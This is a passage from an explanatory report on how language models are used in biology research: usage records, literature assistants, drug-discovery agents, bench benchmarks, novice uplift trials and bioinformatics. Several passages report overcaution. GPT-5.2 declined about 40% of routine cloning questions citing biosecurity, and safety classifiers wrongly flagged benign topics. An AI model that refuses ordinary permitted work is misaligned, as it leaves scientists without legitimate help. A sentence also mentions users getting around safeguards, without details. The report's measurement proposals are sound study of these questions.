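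An Anthropic survey of social scientists suggests how large the undercount might be. According to The Decoder's news report, 39% of the economists surveyed said they used a coding agent more than once a week, which is more than ten times the highest rate in Yang's data. The survey covered agents from several companies and may have attracted keen users, so the true undercount is probably smaller. Even so, Yang's comparisons between fields and career stages are more useful than his overall percentage, if scientists in different fields are about equally likely to make their code public.

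### People the records leave out

For biology, the largest gap in these records is business customers. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers from their published results, as did the three outside groups that studied Claude use in 2026. The Economic Index covers API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, but a drug company that reaches Claude through a cloud provider would not appear in it. OpenAI describes its January data as a full random sample of ChatGPT conversations, which excludes its API.

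Some organisations also have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. Hospitals and drug companies have obvious reasons to want such agreements. Springer Nature's survey found that academics often use free or personal accounts. Published records therefore probably overrepresent universities relative to industry.

Questions from students can make scientific use look larger than it is. A developer who sees a question about a virus rarely knows whether an undergraduate or a virologist asked it. Sorting questions by difficulty helps a little, but graduate courses cover the same material as research.

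A language model developer's records do not cover specialised tools that a laboratory runs on its own computers, such as Boltz-2 or OpenFold3 for structure prediction, unless an agent such as Claude Science starts the job. Nor do they cover open-weight language models run the same way. A virologist who keeps getting refusals may switch to one of these models, and the developer's records would then show less demand for virology. Any count based on those records after a safeguard takes effect will therefore miss some of the people the safeguard affects most.

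### How a developer could count restricted biology requests

To show what share of biology requests fall in restricted areas, a developer would first have to publish the total number of biology requests and define each restricted category. Figures for how often a product falls back to a weaker model reflect the classifier's decisions, including its mistakes. The number of accounts banned for dangerous biology covers only the few users the company judged to be a threat.

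The usual grouping method would work badly here. If 2% of a million sampled conversations were about biology, and one in a thousand of those was in a restricted area, the sample would contain 20 such conversations. Split across several subjects, they could fall below the minimum group size and be left out. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small, so a few questions about toxins might end up among unrelated ones. The groups also change from one run to the next, even on the same data.

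Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is. A model would assign every biology conversation in a much larger sample to one of the restricted categories or to "none". The "none" option is essential because Claude tends to find a problem when a question implies there is one, and its descriptions can make minor issues look serious.

The model would still make mistakes, and the developer would have to publish how often. If s is the share of restricted requests that the model labels correctly, f is the share of other requests that it labels as restricted by mistake, and m is the share it labels as restricted overall, then the true share p is:

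p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the model labelled 3% of biology requests as restricted, catching 90% of the requests that really were restricted and wrongly labelling 2% of the others. The true share of restricted requests would be (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. A developer that published only the 3% would make restricted requests look almost three times as common as they were.

To estimate s and f, biologists would have to read and label some conversations themselves. Anthropic's published accuracy tests can't replace this work because they measured how well the system identified topics, and judging whether a request falls in a restricted area is harder. The biologists could use conversations from users who agreed to share them, although people with sensitive projects might be the least willing to agree.

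The developer would also need to report how many restricted requests its safeguards stopped, how many other biology requests they stopped, and whether each user got a refusal or a weaker model. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar for Anthropic's general safety classifiers in 2024. They had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average score for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers flagged that group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements included job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, all of which the classifiers had wrongly flagged. The same comparison within biology could show whether safeguards flag topics such as vaccine research or food safety too often.

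These figures should cover accounts as well as requests, because a researcher who rephrases a blocked question five times produces five flags. They should also separate products and types of customer, because homework and health questions would dominate a single average over everyone who asks about biology and hide a high rate among virologists.

Cost is a weak reason not to publish such data, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Competition is a stronger reason, because rivals can learn about a company's customers from usage data. Detailed rates might also help attackers find topics that the safeguards cover poorly, though using broad categories would reduce that risk. Anthropic has already released similar material. When its three outside partners' results included rule-breaking, it withheld descriptions of how users got around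 safeguards and shared most of the rest. The withholding affected less than 5% of the categories in each study.

Those partners, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, wrote their own questions and received only grouped results. A biosecurity group could work the same way, but it would need a different sample. Each partner's sample had about 250,000 conversations. At the illustrative rates above, a random sample of that size would contain 5,000 conversations about biology and only five in a restricted area. Anthropic would have to select biology conversations first and include those from business customers, which the pilot left out.

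## How does AI help with reading papers and planning experiments?

An AI agent can search hundreds of papers to answer a single question, and it seldom invents references when it can search real databases. Its summaries still leave out important findings and misstate others. Some systems also propose hypotheses. A few of their suggestions have worked in laboratory cells, but nobody has yet shown that these systems choose experiments better than scientists do.

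### How a literature assistant works

Suppose the student surveying hospital wastewater asks which resistance genes other surveys found most often. The assistant turns the question into searches, adding synonyms such as "sewage" and "effluent", and retrieves matches from an index such as PubMed, the main free database of biomedical papers. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics*, a review of agent systems, describes an agent that does this and then reads the full texts.

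The assistant next selects the passages most relevant to the question, often by comparing their embeddings with the question's. A language model writes an answer from those passages and attaches a citation to each claim. Some systems then check the draft. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes one that criticises its answer, retrieves more papers and revises.

### Where errors enter

AI chat tools can miss papers when searching the literature. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians put the same requests to six chat tools. The average reply listed 4.9 citations, some of them invented, whereas a simple PubMed search on one of the topics returned 36 articles. Librarians who typed identical prompts often received different papers. The tools have changed since these tests in August and September 2024, but the lack of repeatability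 still matters for systematic reviews, which need a search that other people can run again.

A model that cites from memory often invents references. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi switched off web search and asked three models for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*). Of 300 references, 28.3% did not exist and 55% contained some error. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

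Access to databases largely prevents models from inventing citations. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that could search biomedical databases and found that only 0.7% did not exist. The two studies used different models and questions, but the difference between their results is large enough to take seriously.

A real paper may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. One model in Jeong's study wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, which is roughly correct, but it cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A language model used as a judge rated 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting their claims, and a second judge rated 10.6% that way. At those rates, a summary with 30 real citations would contain three to five that don't support their claims. Both figures are provisional because no medical experts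 have checked them, and non-expert readers flagged fewer errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test, not limited to biology, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

Summaries can also drop the conditions on a finding, so that a result from one hospital in one summer becomes a statement about hospitals in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Those models are now old, but newer agents make similar mistakes.

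### How good is the whole answer?

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, systematic reviews that many clinicians treat as the standard for medical evidence. The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave each agent a review's question and let it search the web, but blocked access to the review itself.

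They then split each answer into single facts and scored it in two ways. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covers. Precision rewards facts that the review supports and penalises contradictions:

precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

The overall score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2. Its precision is the share supported (0.5) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.45. If it covers 4 of the review's 10 conclusions, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42. The best of the eight systems in the main test averaged 0.337, and a newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95.

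The test is strict in some respects. A true statement lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, and the test blocks access to the review, which real users can usually find. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, was tested without this block and scored 0.522.

Even so, 50.8% of OpenEvidence's answers contradicted the review at least once. The error rate per fact could be much lower, since a rate of 3.4% would produce at least one contradiction in about half of answers with 20 independent facts. Some apparent errors may also be matters of judgement, since two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed only 69% of the time.

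Better search alone is unlikely to fix these errors. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of agents at work and found mistakes in synthesis in 18 of them and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in six. Some agents presented very uncertain evidence as firm, and some reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A researcher who plans to build on a finding therefore still has to read the paper.

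### A partner for planning

Experts interviewed for *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) said that scientists use language models mainly as "thought-partners" that synthesise literature and suggest better experimental questions, rather than to do research autonomously. The wastewater student might plan to compare two wards by counting resistance genes in their drains. A model could suggest measuring resistance genes relative to total bacteria, because a ward with more patients will produce more bacteria of every kind. It could also suggest passing clean water through the same filters as a control, to check whether the equipment is contaminated.

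This use depends less on perfect accuracy, because the student can often judge a suggestion by thinking it through. But the evidence for it comes from interviews, which cannot show whether the resulting experiments were better.

### How Robin found a drug candidate

Robin, a system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, takes the name of a disease and proposes existing drugs that might treat it. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe applying it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Their paper, *Robin*, is an earlier version of the one *Nature* published in May 2026.

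Robin first wrote general questions about the disease, and a literature agent answered them from 151 papers. Robin then used the answers to list ten possible causes and, for each, a laboratory test that could show whether a drug helps. A language model compared these proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that clears away debris at the back of the eye. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells take up more debris.

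The system then drew on about 400 more papers to propose 30 drugs, and a second literature agent wrote a report on each. The judge made 300 comparisons between pairs of reports. A statistical model turned the results into a ranking by giving each drug a strength, s, so that the chance of drug A beating drug B is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A drug with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. People contributed to this step as well, because the judge's instructions came from comparisons by human experts.

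The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available. The researchers grew the cells, added the drugs and beads, measured the fluorescence and uploaded the data. They also chose the kind of analysis Robin ran, and Robin's data agent relied heavily on expert-written prompts. The analysis identified Y-27632, a research compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK.

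Robin next suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on. People did the laboratory work and the initial data processing, and the data agent found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats. Robin also used the first round of results to propose more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

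The estimates of ripasudil's effect show why people need to check the AI's analysis. In the early version of the paper, Robin's analysis gave a 7.5-fold increase in uptake, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. The published paper reports 1.89-fold from Robin and 1.75-fold from the human analysis, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a news summary.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That overstates Robin's role, given the experts' prompts and the change to the test, but Robin did propose the central idea and the drug, ripasudil. The idea was a modest step, because ROCK blockers were already candidates for the other main form of the disease, and Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that the ROCK blocker Y-27632 helps these cells take up debris. The team conceded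 in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that this was not yet a bold leap by AI. Nobody has tested ripasudil in patients with the disease.

### Do these systems choose better experiments?

Google's Co-Scientist, which *Nature* published alongside Robin, works in a similar way. Its agents propose hypotheses, debate them, rank them in a tournament and revise the best. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that cancer specialists chose five drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second round, limited to drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, one of three worked well. For liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of three suggested targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

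These success rates are hard to interpret because the researchers did not test drugs that specialists had picked without the system. Success in cells is also an easy standard to meet. The drug from the second round, KIRA6, inhibited one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, far below the 180 needed for non-cancerous control cells. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose strong enough for them would probably harm healthy cells too.

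Co-Scientist took two days to propose how pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between bacterial species. Its hypothesis matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. This shows that the system can reach a good hypothesis quickly, though the group had already chosen a question that had an answer.

Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes a study at Stanford's Lundberg Lab that should provide a fairer comparison. Human experts and Claude each predict which genes affect cilia, the antenna-like structures on cells, and the lab then tests the whole genome to check their predictions. The two lists need to be about the same length, since a longer list will include more correct genes by chance. The study was still under way in January 2026. Its result would matter in practice because a single focused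 screen can cost more than $20,000.

### Are ideas or experiments the bottleneck?

Google DeepMind (2026) argues that the search for good ideas has become "a significant bottleneck for progress". One objection is that biologists already have more ideas than they can test, because cells take time to grow and trials take years. Teran's experts partly agree with this objection, naming physical laboratory work and a shortage of data as major constraints.

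Simple arithmetic shows the force of the objection. If reading and planning take up a share p of a project and AI makes them s times faster, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − p) + p/s

With p at 20% and a tenfold speed-up, the project takes 82% as long. Even instant planning could save only 20%.

But slow experiments also make good choices more valuable. If one candidate in 20 works, a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs 20 tests on average to find one that works. If AI raised the rate to one in ten, the laboratory would need only ten. In the same project, where experiments take 80% of the time, that would save 40% of the total, more than twice as much as the faster planning would. So the main question is whether AI improves the choice of experiments.

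The evidence for speed is stronger. FutureHouse went from conceiving Robin to submitting a paper in two and a half months. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek report that the company Insilico Medicine can go from an idea to a drug candidate ready for preclinical testing in nine months, compared with the usual three to five years. The same report puts the success rate of AI-designed drugs in Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients, at about 40%. This is the industry average, so by this measure the AI-designed drugs were no better chosen than others. However, the drugs that have finished Phase II came from older AI systems, and designing a molecule is a different task from choosing a hypothesis.

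### What this work requires

Literature assistants need full texts, because abstracts often omit the dose, the strain of bacteria or the type of patient. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. It also has little access to negative results, so an idea that failed in a laboratory will still look new if the laboratory never published the failure.

Researchers also need citations they can check quickly, ideally with a link to the passage or figure behind each claim. A paper's author remains responsible for its citations. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented reference can sometimes count as misconduct under US federal rules.

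A model also needs live access to databases to find a trial published last month or a recent retraction, because its training data stop at a fixed date.

Finally, the assistant has to be able to finish the search. Robin drew on about 550 papers for one disease, and a classifier that screens files and search results could flag any of them. If each paper independently had a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a classifier, about 42% of searches that size would be interrupted. In practice, the interruptions would mostly affect people who study infectious disease or toxins, since their papers are most likely to look dangerous.

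## How much does a language model help at the laboratory bench?

Language models now outscore expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but there is much less evidence that they help people do the work. In the largest trial so far, beginners with AI completed a core set of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025. There seems to be no published wet-lab trial of trained scientists.

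### A PCR that gives no product

Scientists at the bench ask for help with adapting a protocol, calculating reagent amounts and finding out why a step failed. All three tasks come up in the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA. The scientist mixes the sample with an enzyme, the building blocks of DNA and two primers, which are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. Each cycle of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies. If the reaction works, the copied DNA appears as a band on a gel.

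Suppose the student surveying hospital wastewater runs a PCR for a resistance gene and sees no band. A good answer from a model would start with the positive control, a tube of DNA known to contain the gene. A list of twenty possible causes wouldn't help much, even if all of them were correct. If the control gave no band either, the reaction failed, perhaps because the student left out an ingredient or set the wrong temperature. If the control did give a band, the cause is in the sample. Substances from the wastewater may be blocking the enzyme, there may be too little DNA, or the gene may not be there.

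The answer should then suggest a cheap test to tell these causes apart. The student could dilute the sample tenfold, which also dilutes whatever is blocking the enzyme. Because the copies double with each cycle, starting with a tenth of the DNA delays the product by only a few cycles:

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3

A band after dilution would suggest interference. If there is still no band, the student can add some of the positive-control DNA to the wastewater sample and rerun the reaction. If no band appears then either, something in the sample is still blocking the reaction. If one does appear, the gene is probably absent or too rare to detect. That would be a finding about the hospital, and a model that only suggested fixes to the reaction would miss it.

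The quantities also have to be right. To bring a primer from a stock of 10 micromolar to 0.5 micromolar in a 25-microlitre reaction, the student needs:

0.5 × 25 / 10 = 1.25 microlitres

Twenty reactions, with 10% extra, need 27.5 microlitres. If the model misplaced the decimal point, the student could get another blank gel and look for the cause in the wrong place.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

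LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for practical research tasks in biology, such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and correcting protocols. It used multiple-choice questions. Some concern cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. Models have since exceeded the human score on these cloning questions, although the human comparison has known weaknesses.

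*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor with 1,912 tasks. For each of its 125 protocol questions, an expert took a real protocol and introduced an error, such as a changed incubation temperature. The question describes the bad result this would cause, and the model has to find the error. It may give only one answer, because models tend to suggest several changes at once. The format resembles the student's PCR problem, but here the written protocol always contains an error, whereas at the bench the protocol may be fine and the problem may be something else, such as an expired reagent.

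Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025 has the best score for the protocol questions on Edison Scientific's leaderboard, at 61.6%. Newer models may well do better. LABBench2 has no human baseline. The nearest comparison comes from OpenAI, which rewrote LAB-Bench's protocol questions so that models had to answer in their own words. Experts scored 54% on that version, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8%.

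Refusals can also lower these scores. In results from UK Government BEIS's *LABBench2*, a public version of the test, GPT-5.2 cited biosecurity in declining about 40% of the 14 questions on cloning, an everyday technique in molecular biology.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology, including methods with dual-use potential, but leaves out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of 279 questions, of which 172 need an image. Each question lists several statements, and a model has to pick out every true one. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Experts answering under the same rule averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resources except language models and colleagues.

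That score looks poor for experts, but the marking explains much of it. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and a question has seven statements, the chance of a fully correct answer is q⁷, assuming the judgements are independent:

0.80⁷ ≈ 0.21

0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52

Someone who is right about 80% of single statements would therefore score 21%, while someone who is right about 91% would score 52%. In early 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test. SecureBio has since tested an OpenAI model before its release and measured a score of 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. If these scores are converted to accuracy on single statements, the model is still ahead of a typical expert, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

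### Tests with messier evidence

Newer benchmarks come closer to daily laboratory work, and models do less well on them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test from LAB-Bench, uses 20 decisions from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed at the time and must decide what to do next. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

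GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 or 8 points either way. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Similarly, a model may know that wastewater can block a PCR and still not think of diluting the sample. But the scoring is strict, because an agent can lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose.

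*LifeSciBench* covers a wider range of professional work in 750 tasks, each with a marking scheme written by experts. The best of five models, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and all five failed the same 171. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI created it because many existing tests use images selected for publication, whereas scientists at the bench have to interpret failed experiments and ambiguous images.

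### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

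Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They had five tasks: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, cloning DNA, producing a harmless virus with a fluorescent marker, and measuring the amount of an RNA molecule. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

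The AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the results.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed it. The risk ratio divides one share by the other:

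(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 favours AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The intervals for the separate tasks also include 1.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, AI against internet only | 95% confidence interval |
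|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Cloning DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The best evidence of a benefit comes from growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% respectively, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because AI may have affected who kept attending.

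AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. After seeing the low completion rates, they also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

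The trial was too small for success rates this low. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out very large effects more confidently than small ones.

### Two smaller studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the other five.

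With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about 26% of the time. The paper reports totals of four and three out of five after two attempts, but its account of the internet group's attempts adds up to only two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the final totals harder to interpret.

The researchers' observations are more useful than the numbers. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which accepted speech and video, often told users to press a red button on machines that had none. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

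AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The researchers describe the improvement as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

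On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was better than experts working without AI. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had expert scores. AI gave no advantage on a long virology exercise for which every participant received the key research paper, so part of its value elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. That result is less certain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions.

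### Why the results differ

The age of the models cannot explain the gap between the two larger studies. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used models of about the same generation, and several of the same ones. The tasks were different. A computer-based task ends with a correct answer, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry it out. In simplified form:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out

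Weak hands-on skill can hide a large improvement in planning. Suppose AI doubled the share of beginners with a sound plan from 30% to 60%, but only one in ten of those with a sound plan could carry it out. The success rate would rise from 3% to 6%. With 77 people in each group, about two would succeed without AI and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lack of hands-on skill doesn't fully explain the results. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize unhealthy cells, yet more than half of the beginners working without AI succeeded. Far fewer succeeded at cloning, which depends more on choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents beforehand. The models often chose the wrong ones. People with AI made their first request for cloning materials sooner than those without it, but took about as long to request the correct ones.

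A later analysis of participants' conversations supports this explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, and one newer model recommended the correct fragments and assembly method where an older one had got both wrong. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find a larger benefit.

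Beginners also have to know what to ask. An expert who writes a benchmark question includes the relevant details and uses the right terms. A beginner with a blank gel may not know that the positive control matters, and so may leave it out of the question. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while beginners using models scored 42.2%. The beginners either failed to get the right answers from the models or did not trust the right answers they got.

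In the Boston trial, participants who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in writing.

The time limit also mattered, because participants worked on several tasks in parallel and the RNA task became available only at session 23. With another month, some of those who were further along when the trial ended might have finished. Scientists with longer projects could therefore benefit from faster progress even if it wasn't enough to finish a task within the trial.

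### What about trained scientists?

Results for beginners are a poor guide to what experts would gain. The beginners struggled to carry out good suggestions and recognise bad ones. A trained scientist can do both, but also needs less help. An experienced molecular biologist, for example, would check the positive control without asking. The gain may be largest for people who move into a neighbouring field, such as a chemist who starts growing cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such researchers may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

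Controlled studies of experts have mostly used written exercises. In 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students work on planning tasks related to biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the PhDs and by 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clearer effect. PhD-level biologists with AI averaged 0.64 on their written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The Boston trial is a reason to be cautious about both results.

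*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes one case in which immunologists gave GPT-5 Pro their own data on a compound that interferes with how cells use sugar. The model proposed a mechanism and suggested adding mannose, another sugar, to see whether it reversed the effect. The researchers report that the suggestions held up in the laboratory, that the model identified things they had missed, and that it could have saved them a lot of time. However, they were revisiting a problem they had already worked on, and people are more likely to write up a striking success than a failure.

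Wider evidence suggests that the benefit at the bench is still limited. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

A trial of trained scientists would need a measure other than task completion, because most would eventually finish a routine task. Researchers could randomly assign real problems, such as a failed PCR, to be solved with or without AI, then compare the hours and materials used. They could also include scientists working outside their speciality, to test whether AI helps them more.

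### When robots do the handling

A laboratory can avoid the problem of unskilled hands by using robots. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for cell-free protein synthesis, a technique in which molecules taken from cells make a protein in a tube.

GPT-5 analysed the data, proposed explanations and designed the next experiments. The robots mixed the liquids, kept them at the right temperature and sent the data back. The target protein glows, so the robots could measure the yield from its light. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. A technician who set up 96 reactions every working day would need about a year and a half to run as many.

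*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier result, while the yield per litre rose by 27%. The final cost was $422 per gram, which implies a starting point of about $700. Cost per gram is cost per litre divided by grams per litre, so if both changes describe the same mixture, its cost per litre changed by this factor:

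0.60 × 1.27 ≈ 0.76

The mixture itself therefore became about 24% cheaper, and the higher yield accounted for the rest of the saving.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, the repeated cycle of running an experiment and learning from it. The project suited iteration unusually well because each experiment was small and gave a clear number, and a poor suggestion did little harm when the robots could try many others. A student with one week's wastewater samples cannot test many suggestions in this way.

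The experiment also doesn't show how much the language model contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant, and both companies have a commercial interest in the result. A conventional optimisation program with the same robots and the same 36,000 experiments might have found a mixture just as cheap. Researchers would have to run the model and a conventional program side by side to measure the model's contribution.

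## How are language models used for bioinformatics code and genome analysis?

Biologists use language models to write and fix the programs that turn sequencing data into results, and agents can now run much of an analysis themselves. Agents do well on short questions about real data, but the best ones reproduce about half of the published results when they work on whole studies. Many of their mistakes are hard to spot because the code runs without an error.

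### From raw reads to a result

A sequencing machine produces short stretches of DNA sequence called reads. It gives each base (letter) a quality score, Q, based on the estimated chance p that the base is wrong:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(p)

A quality score of 30 means one error in 1,000 bases, and a score of 20 means one in 100. The student surveying hospital wastewater would start with quality control, which means trimming the poor ends of reads and discarding bad reads. A language model can write the script for this and help interpret the quality report. For example, it can explain that scores often fall towards the end of a read.

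The next step is alignment or assembly. Alignment finds where each read matches a known sequence, such as an entry in a database of resistance genes. Assembly joins overlapping reads into longer stretches, which can show which bacterium carries a gene. Many free programs do these jobs, each suited to different kinds of data. A model can recommend a program, write the command and work out why a run crashed. The cause is often simple, such as two files that use different names for the same chromosome.

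The student then classifies the matches and counts the reads that belong to each gene or species. A geneticist studying a patient would instead do variant calling, which identifies where the patient's DNA really differs from a reference genome. If 14 of the 30 reads covering a position show a different base, the patient probably has the change on one of two copies of that chromosome. If only one read shows it, the sequencing machine probably made an error. A language model can explain the output file and suggest what a variant might do, but the geneticist needs to check that suggestion against a database.

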